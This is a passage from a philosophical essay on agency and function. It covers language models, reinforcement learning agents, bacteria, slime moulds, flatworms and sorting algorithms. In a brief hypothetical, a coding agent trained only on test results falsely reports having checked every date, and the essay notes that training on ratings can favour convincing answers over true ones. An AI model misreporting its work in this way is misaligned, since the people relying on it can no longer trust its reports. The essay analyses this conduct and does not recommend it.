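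Whether training counts as selection may not matter for function. Butlin, following Nicholas Shea, treats learning from feedback as a second source of functions beside natural selection. Both processes preserve features because of their effects and build up complex features that produce results reliably, and neither of these happens with the leaking hose. Butlin includes neural networks because training preserves the combinations of weights that have the right effects and modifies the rest. The copying circuit could also have what Millikan calls a derived function. Developers made the training program to reduce error, and the circuit could inherit a function from that program, as the chameleon's pattern does from its source. Either way, the circuit has an etiological function. The case is stronger on Butlin's view because it relies on how the circuit's effects shaped the weights and doesn't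 have to trace the function to what the developers wanted.

### One circuit, three histories

The function then depends on which effect training preserved. Suppose a user pastes in an article that says a bridge opened in 1932, though it actually opened in 1934. The user asks when the bridge opened, the circuit copies the year from the article, and the model answers "1932" in a fluent sentence.

| Training | What strengthened the circuit | What the circuit is for | Is "1932" a failure? |
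|---|---|---|---|
| Text prediction | Copying matched what people had written next | Predicting text | No, if someone writing after the article would probably have put 1932 |
| Human ratings | Copying led to answers that raters preferred | Producing answers that raters prefer | Yes, if the raters checked facts; no, if they judged only how an answer read |
| Task success | Copying led to results that passed a check | Passing the check | Yes, if the check uses the true year; no, if it ignores the year |

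If a model were trained only to predict text, "1934" could even be the failure, because it would be a worse guess at the next word. This matters for grounding, the philosophers' term for whatever makes a word or an internal state be about something in the world. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) argue in *The Vector Grounding Problem* that grounding requires a causal connection to the thing and a history that makes it possible to be right or wrong about it. They think a language model can get the causal connection through human writing, much as most people can talk about enriched uranium without having been near any. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) similarly attributes grounding, if there is any, to the traces that human use of words has left in language.

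For the second requirement, Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish a model's proximate function, predicting the next token, from ultimate functions that it serves by doing so. They argue that training on human ratings can give a model the ultimate function of producing true statements, because developers often instruct raters to reward truthfulness. A false answer then counts as a failure. The model can have this function without being right most of the time, just as prey animals often react to predators that aren't there because a false alarm does less harm than missing a real predator.

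This argument depends on how the ratings worked. Developers usually train a second model to predict the ratings and then adjust the language model to score well with it, so high predicted ratings strengthened the copying circuit. If raters looked up the answers, truth helps to explain the ratings, and the argument works. If they couldn't tell a true answer from a convincing one, the training preserved convincing answers. In most real training, true and convincing answers probably overlapped, so the history doesn't clearly settle which of them the circuit is for. Biologists face the same puzzle with frogs. A frog snaps at small dark moving things, most of which are flies, and it is hard to say whether its visual system is for detecting flies or small dark moving things.

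Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest, more speculatively, that text prediction alone can sometimes produce a function that concerns more than text. They mention Othello-GPT, a model trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. It developed an internal representation of the board, apparently because this helped it predict legal moves. This works because the listed moves followed the rules of the game. Ordinary text, however, contains popular errors as well as facts, and a model that predicts it well has to reproduce both.

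Training on task success gives the narrowest standards. In the coding agent that repairs dates, the copying circuit might carry a file name from an error message into the next command. If it copies the wrong name and the test fails, the circuit has failed to perform its function. But suppose only the tests counted during training, and the agent ends with the false sentence "I have checked every date in the program." That sentence violates no standard that came from training.

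A false answer also doesn't show which part failed. If raters checked facts, the model fails when it answers "1932", but the circuit that copied the year from the article may have worked perfectly, much as a heart pumps normally while it spreads a poison through the body. Perhaps another part should have corrected the year, or perhaps no part malfunctioned and the article was wrong. Similarly, *E. coli*'s receptors may be working normally when they guide the cell towards an inedible imitation of food.

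Two recent papers question the step from function to meaning. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) argues that selection-based theories explain what a state represents in a system that already uses representations, but presuppose such use when they try to explain how it first arose. This objection doesn't apply to functions themselves, since a heart has a function without representing anything. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’*, objects that Coelho Mollo and Millière only add another concept about grounding, which is not itself grounding. This is true, but the concept may still describe grounding correctly.

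### No function of its own

Under the organizational theory, the copying circuit has no function within the model. It fails the first condition because copying a name or a year does not help keep the model in existence. It fails the second because the training program produced the circuit and a disk preserves it. The third condition requires a system that makes parts with different jobs in the course of maintaining itself, and the network has such parts but does not make them this way. So nothing in the model's organization could make the answer "1932" a failure, whatever the training rewarded.

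The two theories disagree here because they locate the standard in different places. Barandiaran and Almendros objected that a model's standards come from outside, since developers choose the measure of error. An etiological theorist can reply that no organism chooses what natural selection favours, either. This is a good reply if the question is whether the circuit has a function. But the normativity condition requires a standard that arises from the system itself, and a history of selection doesn't obviously provide one even for a bacterium. Fulda assumes that the problem of biological agency is separate from the analysis of evolutionary function. Having a function also doesn't make something an agent. Butlin gives the example of the heart, which can perform its function well or badly.

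### Are useful models kept because they are useful?

A defender of AI agency could say that a model does help maintain itself, through the market. A model that answers well attracts customers, who pay the company. The company then buys electricity, replaces worn-out processors and loads more copies of the model, while it takes models that answer badly out of service. Useful models would then persist, like hearts, because of what they do.

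On the etiological theory, much of this argument succeeds. Models compete for customers and server capacity, so one model's success can lead to another being retired sooner, and Garson's condition on populations seems to hold. A successful model's weights are copied many times, which is real reproduction. Whole models therefore plausibly acquire the function of doing whatever made customers choose them, which isn't always telling the truth. If customers prefer confident answers, a fluent error about the bridge may be the kind of output the market favored.

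The argument is weaker for the copying circuit. A company that copies a model copies all its circuits, including useless ones, so being copied gives a circuit a function only if the circuit helps to explain why customers preferred the model to its rivals. If all the rivals have a similar circuit, it doesn't explain that preference, although it may explain why any of them sells at all. The copying circuit's function comes mainly from training.

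On the organizational theory, a model's function depends on which self-maintaining system it helps to maintain. The company makes the model, and the money the model brings in keeps the company going. If the company is a differentiated, self-maintaining system, the model can meet all three conditions as a part of it. Mossio and colleagues leave artefacts for later work, but their example of the doctor listening to the heart already allows for functions that depend on technology and society. The model would be useful to a customer who only rents it in the way that oxygen is useful to a cell, whereas for the company it would be more like an enzyme that the cell makes. A model that answers badly then fails by the company's standard, and the company can replace it and carry on.

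Domestic crops, like language models, persist by being useful to someone else, but crops also maintain themselves. Farmers sow a variety of wheat because it yields well. Once a seedling is growing, though, it draws up water, repairs its leaves and can die in a drought, whatever the price of grain. If the farmer leaves, the plant may keep itself alive for the rest of the season. A language model has no activity of its own that could keep its servers running if its operator left.

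## Whether reinforcement learning produces minimal agents

Butlin argues that an agent must have a goal, not just a function, and that a goal sets a standard for what the whole system does. In his view, reinforcement learning gives machines goals, while other common kinds of training do not. If he is right, some existing programs are minimal agents even though they do nothing to maintain themselves.

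### States, actions and rewards

In reinforcement learning, a program interacts with an environment step by step. At each step it receives the environment's state, s, and chooses an action, a. It then receives a number called the reward, r(s, a), and the environment moves to a new state, s′, with probability p(s′ | s, a). The program's policy, π(a | s), is the probability that it takes action a in state s. Researchers call this setting a Markov decision process. The aim is to find a policy that maximizes the expected value of the discounted return,

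G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where r₀ is the reward at the first step, r₁ the reward at the next, and so on. The discount factor γ, usually between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

Suppose a game offers two opening moves. Taking a coin earns 1 point and ends the game. Buying a key costs 1 point, but on the next move the key opens a chest worth 10. With γ = 0.9, the coin has a return of 1 and the key has a return of −1 + 0.9 × 10 = 8. A program that maximized only the immediate reward would take the coin.

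A common method called Q-learning can find the better move by trial and error. The program keeps an estimate, Q(s, a), of the return it can expect after taking action a in state s. After each move it calculates the error

R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a),

where R is the reward it has just received and a′ is the action with the highest estimate in the new state. It then changes Q(s, a) to reduce the error. If all estimates start at 0 and the program corrects half of each error, learning might begin like this:

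1. The program buys the key. The error is −1, so the estimate for buying falls to −0.5.
2. It opens the chest. The error is 10, so the estimate for opening rises to 5.
3. In the next game it buys the key again. The error is now −1 + 0.9 × 5 − (−0.5) = 4, so the estimate for buying rises to 1.5.

The key's estimate is now higher than the coin's can ever be. This depends on the program sometimes choosing moves at random, because the key seemed the worse choice after the first game. Over many games, the key's estimate approaches 8.

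### From Dretske's criterion to Butlin's

Butlin starts from the work of the philosopher Fred Dretske, who held that behaviour is action when thought governs it. For Dretske, an output is an action under three conditions:

- The system has an internal state that is correlated with some feature of the environment.
- The system learns to produce the output when it is in that state.
- It learns this partly because the state is correlated with the feature.

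Dretske's account of agency requires learning. When a bird learns to eat red pellets, for example, its visual system enters a certain state when a red pellet is in view, and pecking in that state brings food. The bird comes to peck at red pellets because the state indicated them. A thermostat and the scarlet gilia, a plant whose flowers change colour at the height of summer, don't qualify as agents on this account because they don't learn. Dennett objected that it is unclear why learning should matter more than evolution or design. Butlin suggests that agents need some independence from what their designers knew, but he mostly accepts Dretske's learning requirement so that he can make a different argument.

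He himself objects that Dretske's conditions also fit AlexNet, a 2012 neural network that sorts images into 1,000 categories. AlexNet learned by supervised learning, in which the training program shows the network an image, compares its answer with the correct label and adjusts the weights. The network develops patterns of activity that correlate with pictures of pandas, and training links those patterns to the output "panda" because of that correlation. AlexNet therefore meets all three conditions, but it doesn't seem to be pursuing anything.

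Butlin compares AlexNet with DQN, a 2015 system that used Q-learning to play Atari video games at a human level. DQN received the screen's pixels and changes in the score. Unlike AlexNet, it was not given the correct answers during training, and its moves affected which screen it saw next. To play well, it had to learn to reach situations from which it could score.

Butlin derives what he calls the instrumental view from this contrast. On this view, an entity is an agent if and only if it produces some outputs selectively in response to inputs, through a process that includes learning and is sensitive to instrumental value. A process is sensitive to instrumental value if it is influenced by information about how outputs lead to later inputs, and if its function is to promote a particular kind of feedback over a whole episode of interaction. The player buys the key because buying it led to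 the chest. AlexNet can't learn to do anything for this kind of reason, because its answer to one image has no effect on which image comes next.

The argument relies on the intuition that DQN is an agent and AlexNet is not. Butlin recognizes that his view needs a further test, and suggests that it would gain support if it counted most animals as agents but not most other organisms. *E. coli* would then probably not be an agent. Its swimming changes what it senses next, but its memory lasts only seconds, and nothing in the mechanism described earlier changes how it swims based on how previous runs turned out. This isn't certain, because natural selection did shape how it swims, and Butlin says in places that a suitable kind of selection might also produce goals. On the stricter reading, which leaves out natural selection, his criterion reverses the result of Barandiaran and colleagues, since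 it counts a game-playing program as an agent but not the bacterium. He sets their account aside as too focused on biology and does not argue against it.

### Looking ahead

Q-learning is "model-free" because the program stores the values of actions but not what they lead to. Other programs learn a model of the environment and use it to search forward. R-Max, for example, keeps one table of which state tends to follow each action and another of the expected rewards. It calculates the consequences of every possible sequence of actions up to a fixed number of steps and starts on the best one.

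Butlin (2023) argues in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency* that systems that search forward in this way are capable of more than minimal agency, and that their behaviour may reasonably count as acting for reasons. The game shows why this is plausible. Suppose someone empties the chest and corrects the reward table of a program that searches forward. The program recalculates and takes the coin in the next game. A Q-learner would keep buying the key until several games without the 10 points had lowered its estimates. The program with a model bases its choice on the consequence it predicts, much as a person who deliberates bases a choice on a reason.

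*Agency as a functional kind* (2026) identifies the essential property of agents as the ability to make counterfactual models of the outcomes of their actions. A purely model-free learner would apparently not qualify. Butlin sets the threshold lower. He argues that if agency required reasoning at the moment of choice, DQN would be no different from AlexNet, since neither does much of it. But consequences explain DQN's moves, as they explain the moves of a program that searches forward, whereas they don't explain AlexNet's labels. Butlin also thinks planning alone is not enough for agency. He does not count a program that only searches a model supplied by its programmer as an agent, because it has learned nothing.

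### Frozen policies and one-step tasks

Engineers often stop training once a program is good enough and then run it with a fixed policy. Butlin holds that such a program is still an agent, because its actions result from the right kind of learning. On this view, a program that starts with random moves becomes an agent gradually, as learning explains more of what it does.

This answer makes agency depend on a system's history. Suppose an engineer recorded every move of a frozen DQN and used supervised learning to train a second network to make the same moves. Butlin denies that the second network is an agent, because its training was sensitive only to whether it matched the recorded moves. This is awkward because the two networks might behave identically in every game, so no test of their play could show which one was the agent. A copy of DQN's file would presumably still be an agent, at least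 if a copy inherits the original's history, as it does on the etiological theory of function. Butlin can accept these results because he wants to explain why a system produces its outputs, and the explanation for DQN differs from the explanation for the network trained to imitate it. But his distinction is of little help in predicting what a frozen system will do next.

In a multi-armed bandit problem, a program repeatedly chooses among several levers that pay out at different rates. It learns from reward and may become very good at choosing. Butlin says that programs for such problems are not generally agents, because pulling a lever doesn't change the situation in which the program chooses next. On his view, then, reinforcement learning is not sufficient for agency. Even Q-learning would lose its sensitivity to later rewards if an engineer set the discount factor γ to 0.

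### Rewards from designers and from evolution

DQN's programmers set it to maximize the game score, so its standard of success comes from outside, which Barandiaran and colleagues consider insufficient for agency. But animals don't choose what they find rewarding either. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (Hamidi and Deacon, 2025) traces the rewards of artificial systems to engineers' decisions and those of animals ultimately to evolution. A rat finds sugar rewarding because ancestors that sought out sugar were more likely to survive and reproduce.

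Hamidi and Deacon add that some reward signals might arise within an animal's lifetime. On one hypothesis, patterns of neural activity copy themselves with variations and compete, so that a kind of natural selection occurs in the brain. They admit that these mechanisms are hypothetical. Even if the mechanisms exist, an animal would not choose its rewards the way a person chooses a project.

The more important difference is that a reward can mislead a rat about what it needs to survive, as an inedible attractant misleads *E. coli*. A rat that drank only saccharin solution, which is sweet but provides no energy, would keep receiving the reward while it starved. DQN's score can't mislead it in this way, because DQN doesn't need points to keep running and losing a game doesn't endanger it. A designer might leave a loophole that let a program score without playing well, but that would frustrate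 the designer's purpose, not a need of the program.

This doesn't refute Butlin, who uses "norm" for any non-arbitrary standard of success. A history of learning can provide such a standard whether or not the learner has needs. But his argument doesn't show that reinforcement learners meet the 2009 normativity condition. Linking reward to a machine's internal variables, as homeostatic models do, is one attempt to meet it.

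### Language models at three stages of training

Butlin applied his view to language models in 2022. When a model learns to predict text, its guess about one word has no effect on the next passage it sees. Butlin concludes that models trained only this way, such as GPT-3, are not agents. In use, each word the model produces becomes part of its next input, so it would be useful to choose words for what they make possible later, but the model could not have learned to do this in training. It may still imitate the planning of the people who wrote the text, which would put it in the same position as the network that copied DQN's moves.

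Training on ratings is harder to classify. In the simplest version, the model receives a prompt, writes one answer and receives a score, which ends the episode. This is a one-step task, like choosing a lever, if the whole answer counts as one output, but it has many steps if each token counts as an output. Suppose a user asks for the sum of 47 and 38, and the model begins by adding the tens. Those first words don't contain the answer, but they make a correct answer more likely. If the answer is rated well, training reinforces those words because they led to it.

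The model doesn't have to represent this connection. Butlin accepts programs that use Monte Carlo control as agents. After an episode ends, this method averages the total reward that followed each action and favours actions with higher averages.

The 2022 paper mentions InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained on ratings, without deciding whether it is an agent. The PhilPeople abstract of Butlin's later paper, *The agency in language agents*, raises the possibility that language agents are not agents, since they select outputs by querying a language model. According to the teaching slides *Do Language Agents Have Wellbeing?*, he now holds, with qualifications, that chatbots trained on ratings are agents. The slides say this training makes them sensitive to instrumental value at the level of tokens, although it covers single prompts rather than whole conversations. Treating each token as a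 separate step fits how a model runs, since it calculates each one from the text so far. On this view, the only environment the model learns to influence is its own unfinished answer.

Training on tool tasks removes this ambiguity. The 2022 paper doesn't discuss such training, so the verdict here applies Butlin's criterion but isn't his own. Suppose that training rewards the model in the earlier coding agent, which makes its tests print the values they use, only if the program passes the tests at the end of the task. Printing the values doesn't by itself repair the program. If training strengthens the habit because it led to successful repairs, the model has learned to produce an output for its effect on a later input.

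| Stage | Effect of an output on later inputs in training | Does it meet Butlin's condition? |
|---|---|---|
| Text prediction | None | No |
| Ratings of single answers | Each token becomes part of the text for the next | Yes, if tokens count as outputs |
| Tool tasks with many turns | Tool calls change files and produce new results | Yes, if training rewards results over the whole task |

A model therefore first meets the condition when developers train it on ratings, if one counts tokens, or on tool tasks, if one counts only complete answers. Whether a model meets the condition depends on how it acquired its behaviour, so another model that behaves similarly may not meet it. For instance, the smaller DeepSeek models that learned from a larger model's recorded reasoning would not have become agents through that training alone.

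A scaffold can allow a system to learn without changing the model's weights. According to *Do Language Agents Have Wellbeing?*, Butlin's revised criterion requires a system to modify itself in response to information about its goals, so that it becomes more likely to reach them through multi-step interactions. The slides report that he considers a basic chatbot without further training borderline, because it is unclear whether it learns systematically enough from the text it is given. He counts the 25 characters of the simulated town Smallville as agents. The program behind them stores each character's observations, periodically uses a language model to draw conclusions from them and adds these conclusions to later prompts. His clearest case is Reflexion, which evaluates its own attempts and uses the results in later ones. On this view, a model that is not an agent can be part of one, because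 the learning takes place in the scaffold's memory.

### Three assumptions about agents, learning and goals

Reinforcement learning researchers routinely call their programs agents, but they have no general theory of what an agent is. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) attributes this to the field's focus on environments. The field has standard mathematical models of an environment, such as the Markov decision process, but no equivalent for an agent. Q-learning is only one way an agent might work. Butlin's criterion helps to decide which systems qualify as agents, but it doesn't provide a general model of an agent or show where an agent ends and its environment begins.

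Abel and colleagues also object to treating learning as a search for a solution, after which the program can stop learning. An engineer who freezes a policy assumes that there is nothing more to learn. This approach suits board games, which have a best policy. Abel and colleagues would like researchers to also study agents that keep adapting, and to judge them by how they improve.

The third assumption that Abel and colleagues criticize is the reward hypothesis, which holds that every goal amounts to maximizing the expected sum of a single number. In 2023 Michael Bowling and colleagues showed that, if goals are understood as preferences among outcomes, a reward function can capture them only if the preferences satisfy five axioms. One axiom, completeness, requires that any two outcomes be comparable, so no such reward can express the preferences of someone who finds a walk on the beach and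 a breakfast incomparable. Another axiom excludes some common attitudes to risk. Abel and colleagues would drop the first two assumptions entirely but keep reward as one way among others of describing goals. Butlin's argument survives this criticism because he claims only that reinforcement learning can give a system a goal, not that it can give a system every possible goal.

Hamidi and Deacon reply that evolutionary theory offers a better account of adaptation and of multiple goals, but not of agency. They point to algorithms that keep a varied collection of solutions and let each compete only with similar ones. Some of these algorithms change the environment along with the agents, so there is no fixed best solution to find. To explain how multiple goals can depend on one measure, they use the idea of a minimal criterion. An organism only has to survive long enough to reproduce, yet evolution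 has produced flight, vision and hearing without a separate target for each. This shows how one simple test can produce many abilities, but it doesn't answer the completeness objection, which is about whether a single number can represent an individual's preferences.

They argue that evolution can't explain agency, because evolution requires things that already maintain and copy themselves. They also doubt that life began with a self-copying molecule such as RNA, since a molecule carries information only for a system that can read it. They prefer theories that begin with metabolism. They think the standard picture of an agent omits the work a system must do to keep itself going against the second law of thermodynamics, by which an isolated system runs down. In their view, a theory of agency must explain this work, though explaining it isn't enough to account for human agency.

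Their argument is strongest for animals, whose rewards they trace to evolution and bodily regulation. It doesn't show that DQN must have a metabolism, because DQN's reward comes from engineers. To exclude DQN, one also has to assume that an agent's goals must derive from its own survival, and Butlin rejects that assumption.

### Bacteria as reinforcement learners

In *From reinforcement learning to agency*, Seifert, Sealander and colleagues (2024) propose extending reinforcement learning to simple organisms. They combine it with TAME, the biologist Michael Levin's framework for identifying goal-directed behaviour at every level of life. They express a goal in TAME as a reward function that gives 1 when the system reaches the target state and 0 until then. Researchers can then use the mathematics of reinforcement learning to study how a system could find a target that it rarely reaches.

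Their main example is bacterial chemotaxis. When many bacteria swim towards the same food, they soon eat it, and the gradient that guided them disappears. Antonio Celani and Massimo Vergassola argued in 2010 that the bacteria's response suits the worst case. In place of the policy with the highest expected return in one given environment, such a bacterium has the policy whose return is highest in the least favourable environment:

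max over π of (min over environments of expected G).

Seifert and colleagues then ask whether a cell could also predict its surroundings, as model-based learning requires. They use a standard model of a gene circuit in *E. coli*, in which the cell makes messenger molecules at a rate α and each molecule decays at a rate β. They replaced α with the changing brightness of one pixel in a video, and found that the number of molecules carried information about the pixel's later brightness. They conclude that even the simplest organisms might be reinforcement learners.

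The evidence for this is thin. Brightness in a video usually changes gradually, so almost any quantity that follows it with a short delay will help to predict it. The calculation also includes no reward or change of policy. The chemotaxis result shows at most that the behaviour is well suited to a certain objective, which natural selection could have achieved without the cell learning anything. Seifert and colleagues anticipate part of this objection by treating reinforcement learning as a description of the goal more than of the method. They also regard goals as frames that observers assign. But Butlin holds that the method makes a system an agent, so an excellent inherited policy would not make a bacterium one.

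The proposal is more useful for asking which system does the learning. When a rat learns to press a lever for food, cells in its paw touch the lever and cells in its gut receive the food, but no single cell does both. Seifert and colleagues conclude that the memory belongs to the rat as a whole. They see something similar in biofilms, which are dense colonies of bacteria. Bacteria at the edge of a colony could take most of the food, but electrical signals carried by potassium coordinate when the bacteria feed, so that enough food reaches the interior. Seifert and colleagues describe the colony as a single goal-directed agent. Showing that it also learns in Butlin's sense would require evidence that it changes its feeding pattern in response to the results of earlier patterns.

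## Goal-directed behaviour in cells, tissues and organisms without neurons

Biologists have looked for goals in many living systems without neurons, including biofilms. Researchers in basal cognition study sensing, memory, learning and decision-making in cells and in organisms without nervous systems, and try to trace how these capacities evolved. Pamela Lyon, Michael Levin and two colleagues set out this research programme in 2021. In *On the prospects of basal cognition research becoming fully evolutionary*, Fábregas-Tejeda and Sims (2025) contrast it with philosophers' habit of defining cognition first and then asking which organisms satisfy the definition. Basal cognition researchers start from capacities already reported in bacteria, such as memory and anticipation, and look for them and their mechanisms elsewhere.

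### Reaching the same end by different means

*Bioelectric networks* (Levin, 2023) takes its working test from the psychologist William James, who defined intelligence as a degree of "the ability to reach the same goal by different means". Two magnets separated by a piece of wood press against it and never go round it, whereas Romeo looks for another way when a wall separates him from Juliet. Levin recognizes a "goal" much as Fulda does, by whether a system reaches the same end despite disturbances. The system doesn't have to know its goal, live by its own metabolism or learn from results, so the test requires less than either the 2009 conditions or Butlin's criterion.

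Growing bodies provide some of the clearest examples. A kidney tubule normally has about ten cells around its circumference. When researchers made the cells drastically larger, single cells bent round on themselves and formed a tubule of the same diameter. *The Computational Boundary of a "Self"* (Levin, 2019) also describes tadpoles whose eyes and jaws experimenters had moved to the wrong places. The organs travelled along unusual paths and stopped when they had formed a largely normal frog face, whereas a fixed sequence of movements would have left them misplaced.

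### A slime mould in mazes and traps

The slime mould *Physarum polycephalum* is a single cell with millions of nuclei. It can cover 900 square centimetres and crawl up to 5 centimetres an hour. Fluid flows back and forth through the network of tubes that makes up much of its body. *Thoughts from the forest floor* (Reid, 2023) reviews what it can do.

In 2000, Toshiyuki Nakagaki and colleagues let a single-celled slime mould fill a labyrinth and placed food at two points. The cell withdrew from the dead ends and longer routes until one tube remained, along the shortest of four possible paths. Food makes nearby regions contract faster, the contractions push fluid along the network, and tubes that carry more fluid thicken while the others shrink. The shortest route carries the most fluid, so its tube remains without any part of the cell comparing the paths.

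Reid and Madeleine Beekman later used a maze with more than 32,000 routes. At first the slime mould often settled on a path longer than necessary. They then changed the maze so that the cell had to find a new route between the foods. It often withdrew completely, spread out again and built new connections, and it always ended with a path of minimal length. This is closer to James's test than the first maze, because the cell had to find a new means to the same end.

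Some maze results can be explained without such an interpretation. Andrew Adamatzky put food at the centre of a labyrinth whose walls cut through the jelly the slime mould crawled on, so the scent of the food could spread only along the channels. The cell followed the scent to the food.

Slime moulds also respond to the timing of events. *Physarum* slows down in cold, dry air. When researchers exposed it to such air at regular intervals, for example once an hour, the cell slowed down when the fourth exposure was due, even though the air stayed warm and moist. It stopped doing this after several intervals without cold air, but one more cold spell, even six hours later, brought the anticipatory slowing back. The cell might keep time with internal rhythms, though Reid notes that nobody has tested this.

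The evidence that slime moulds learn is mixed. Boisseau and colleagues made slime moulds cross a bridge containing quinine, a bitter repellent, to reach food. Over five days of repeated exposure, the cells became less reluctant to cross. They still avoided caffeine, and cells that had got used to caffeine still avoided quinine, so fatigue or a general loss of sensitivity doesn't explain the change. Biologists call this selective loss of response habituation. A later study using salt as the repellent found that slime moulds absorb the salt and circulate it in their fluid, which may be what makes them tolerant. Another group found that repeated exposure to salt made slime moulds avoid it more.

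*Physarum* leaves a trail of slime and usually avoids places where it finds one, so the trail serves as a kind of memory outside the cell. Reid and colleagues put a U-shaped barrier between a slime mould and a source of glucose, so that a cell moving straight towards the sugar got stuck. Cells escaped much more efficiently on a clean surface than on one the researchers had coated with slime, where a cell could not distinguish its own trail. In a follow-up study with more complicated labyrinths, avoiding the trail slowed cells' escape from dead ends, because the only way out was over their own slime.

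None of these experiments shows that *Physarum* learns which of its movements lead to food, the way a rat learns that pressing a lever does. Reid mentions one published claim that slime moulds learned to associate cold with food, but they may only have got used to the cold. A slime mould would therefore probably not count as an agent on Butlin's criterion, although it finds its way round obstacles better than many machines.

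### Flatworms with two heads and frog cells without a frog

Planarian flatworms have brains, but a headless piece can grow a new head, so the tissue must determine what is missing. Levin thinks electrical signals help it do this. All cells, not only neurons, maintain a voltage across their membranes by controlling the movement of charged atoms. Channels called gap junctions connect many neighbouring cells and let current and small molecules pass between them.

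In 2017, Fallon Durant, Levin and colleagues cut the heads and tails off flatworms and briefly exposed the middle pieces to octanol, a chemical that blocks gap junctions. About a quarter of the pieces grew a head at each end. The rest grew into normal-looking worms, but when the researchers cut these again in plain water, about the same proportion grew two heads. The normal-looking worms differed from untreated worms in the pattern of voltages across the body. The treatment had not changed their genes, and the researchers could find no difference in their stem cells or in the activity of the main genes that mark head and tail. When the researchers altered the voltages again, later regeneration returned to normal.

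Levin compares such a change to resetting a thermostat, because the tissue still repairs itself but towards a different body. A sceptic could say that the chemical merely flipped a switch with two stable positions, and Durant and colleagues also describe the voltage pattern as a switch. But each position leads the tissue to rebuild a whole anatomy after an injury, which makes the case more like a goal. The outcome repeatedly depends on chance, however, and this fits the thermostat comparison poorly, since a single set point for either a normal or a two-headed body should give the same result every time.

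Xenobots are clusters of cells from embryos of the frog *Xenopus laevis*. In 2021, Douglas Blackiston, Levin and colleagues took cells that would have become skin and let them develop apart from the embryo. The cells formed small balls and grew cilia, the beating hairs that normally move mucus over a tadpole's skin. The balls swam using their cilia, and when cut deeply, they closed the wound and recovered their shape. In another experiment that year, xenobots in a dish of loose frog cells pushed the cells into piles, and some of the piles developed into new swimmers. The process soon died out, but it lasted longer when the researchers gave the first generation a shape designed by a search algorithm.

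Zhang, Goldstein and Levin (2024), in *Classical Sorting Algorithms as a Model of Morphogenesis*, cite such constructs as evidence that ordinary cells have abilities that their usual neighbours keep hidden. That seems right, but some of the experiments are better evidence of goals than others. Recovering from a cut meets James's test in a simple way. The piles are weaker evidence, because anything moving among loose objects may push them together.

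### A self as large as its goals

Levin (2019) proposes that a self extends as far as its goals do, so its boundary encloses the events in space and time that it can measure, model and try to affect. He calls this region a cognitive light cone, after the physics diagram of the events that a given event can influence. A bacterium tries to control conditions in and very near itself over a short period, while a person may work towards something that will happen on the other side of the planet after their death.

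One explanation of how small selves become large ones is that cells connect their feedback loops. A cell can regulate its acidity by measuring it, comparing it with a set point and correcting the difference. Gap junctions connect many such loops, so each cell's measurements partly reflect conditions elsewhere. The tissue can then have a set point, such as limb length, that would make no sense for one cell. Because the cells also act together, they can correct errors on that larger scale.

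Cells in a frog embryo coordinate which genes they switch on. One side of the embryo must switch on the genes for "left" and the other the genes for "right". Interfering with the earlier signals makes it random which set a side switches on, but the cells on that side still switch on the same genes as each other. Levin interprets cancer as a failure of this kind of cooperation. In his account, a cell that stops helping to maintain an organ goes back to the smaller goals of a single cell, and so the boundary of its self shrinks.

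Barandiaran and colleagues define an individual's boundary by self-production, while Levin defines it by goals. Levin says he is looking for useful ways to mark off individuals in a given context rather than a sharp line, and he regards his definition as complementary to others. By his definition, a single body can contain many selves, because molecular networks, cells, tissues and organs may each pursue their own goals.

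### What measuring the boundary would take

Levin describes his measure as semi-quantitative, so it is reasonable to ask what a number would mean. One way to obtain it would be to disturb something the system might care about, at different distances, and record how much of the disturbance the system has reversed after different times. For a disturbance at distance r and a waiting time t, define

C(r, t) = 1 − (error remaining when the system can respond) / (error remaining when researchers block the response).

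Suppose a salamander loses 30 millimetres of a leg and has regrown all but 1.5 millimetres several months later. If researchers block regrowth in another salamander and it is still missing 30 millimetres, C is 1 − 1.5/30 = 0.95. A single skin cell in a dish, which does nothing to replace the missing length, would score 0. The boundary would be where C falls below some agreed value.

Such a score would still not be enough, because a marble that returns to the bottom of a bowl from any side would also score well if blocking its response meant holding it in place. Researchers would also have to put obstacles in the way and see whether the system finds another route. A low score would not rule out a goal, since the system may be too weak to reach it. Finally, millimetres suit legs and journeys but not everything that Levin counts as a goal. He also treats changes in gene activity and body chemistry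 as movements through their own kinds of space, and there is no obvious way to compare the sizes of goals in different spaces.

### A list of numbers as a simple tissue

Zhang and colleagues wanted to try out these ideas on a system with no undiscovered mechanism in it. They used computer programs that put numbers in order, which they compare to an embryo putting organs in order from head to tail. Normally one program rearranges the whole list. Zhang and colleagues instead treated each number as a "cell" that follows its own rules:

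- In their version of Bubble sort, a cell swaps places with a neighbour if the two are in the wrong order.
- In Insertion sort, a cell can move only to the left, and only when the cells there are already in order.
- In Selection sort, a cell aims for a position, at first the far left, and takes it if the cell there has a larger value. Otherwise it aims one place further to the right.

They ran each version 100 times on lists of 100 cells. In some runs they "froze" up to three cells, which could then no longer start a swap. In the harsher form of freezing, other cells couldn't move them either.

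All three versions sorted the undamaged lists. With frozen cells, they left fewer numbers out of order than the standard programs did. When three cells were immovable, Bubble sort left an average of 5.37 errors and Selection sort left 2.91. Some of these errors were unavoidable because an immovable cell may be stuck in the wrong place.

Zhang and colleagues put more weight on what they call delayed gratification, which means moving away from a goal to get closer to it later. They measured how well sorted a list was by counting the cells larger than their left-hand neighbour. If this count fell by 2 and then rose by 3, the score was (3 − 2)/2 = 0.5. Bubble sort's average score was 0.24 without frozen cells and 0.29, 0.32 and 0.37 with one, two and three frozen cells. Insertion sort's rose from 1.1 to 1.19, and Selection sort's showed no clear trend. Because Bubble sort and Insertion sort backtracked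 more when more cells were frozen, Zhang and colleagues conclude that the backtracking wasn't random, and they write of "the beginnings of minimal agency".

This depends on how one measures order. In the list 2, 4, 1, 3, two of the three neighbouring pairs are in order. Bubble sort may swap the 4 and the 1, which gives 2, 1, 4, 3 and leaves only one neighbouring pair in order. By Zhang and colleagues' measure, the list has moved away from its goal. But if one counts all six pairs, three were in the wrong order before the swap and only two are afterwards. Swapping two neighbours that are in the wrong order always reduces the number of pairs in the wrong order by one. Bubble sort and Insertion sort therefore never backtrack by that measure, with or without frozen cells, and their lists do not go round an obstacle as Romeo would.

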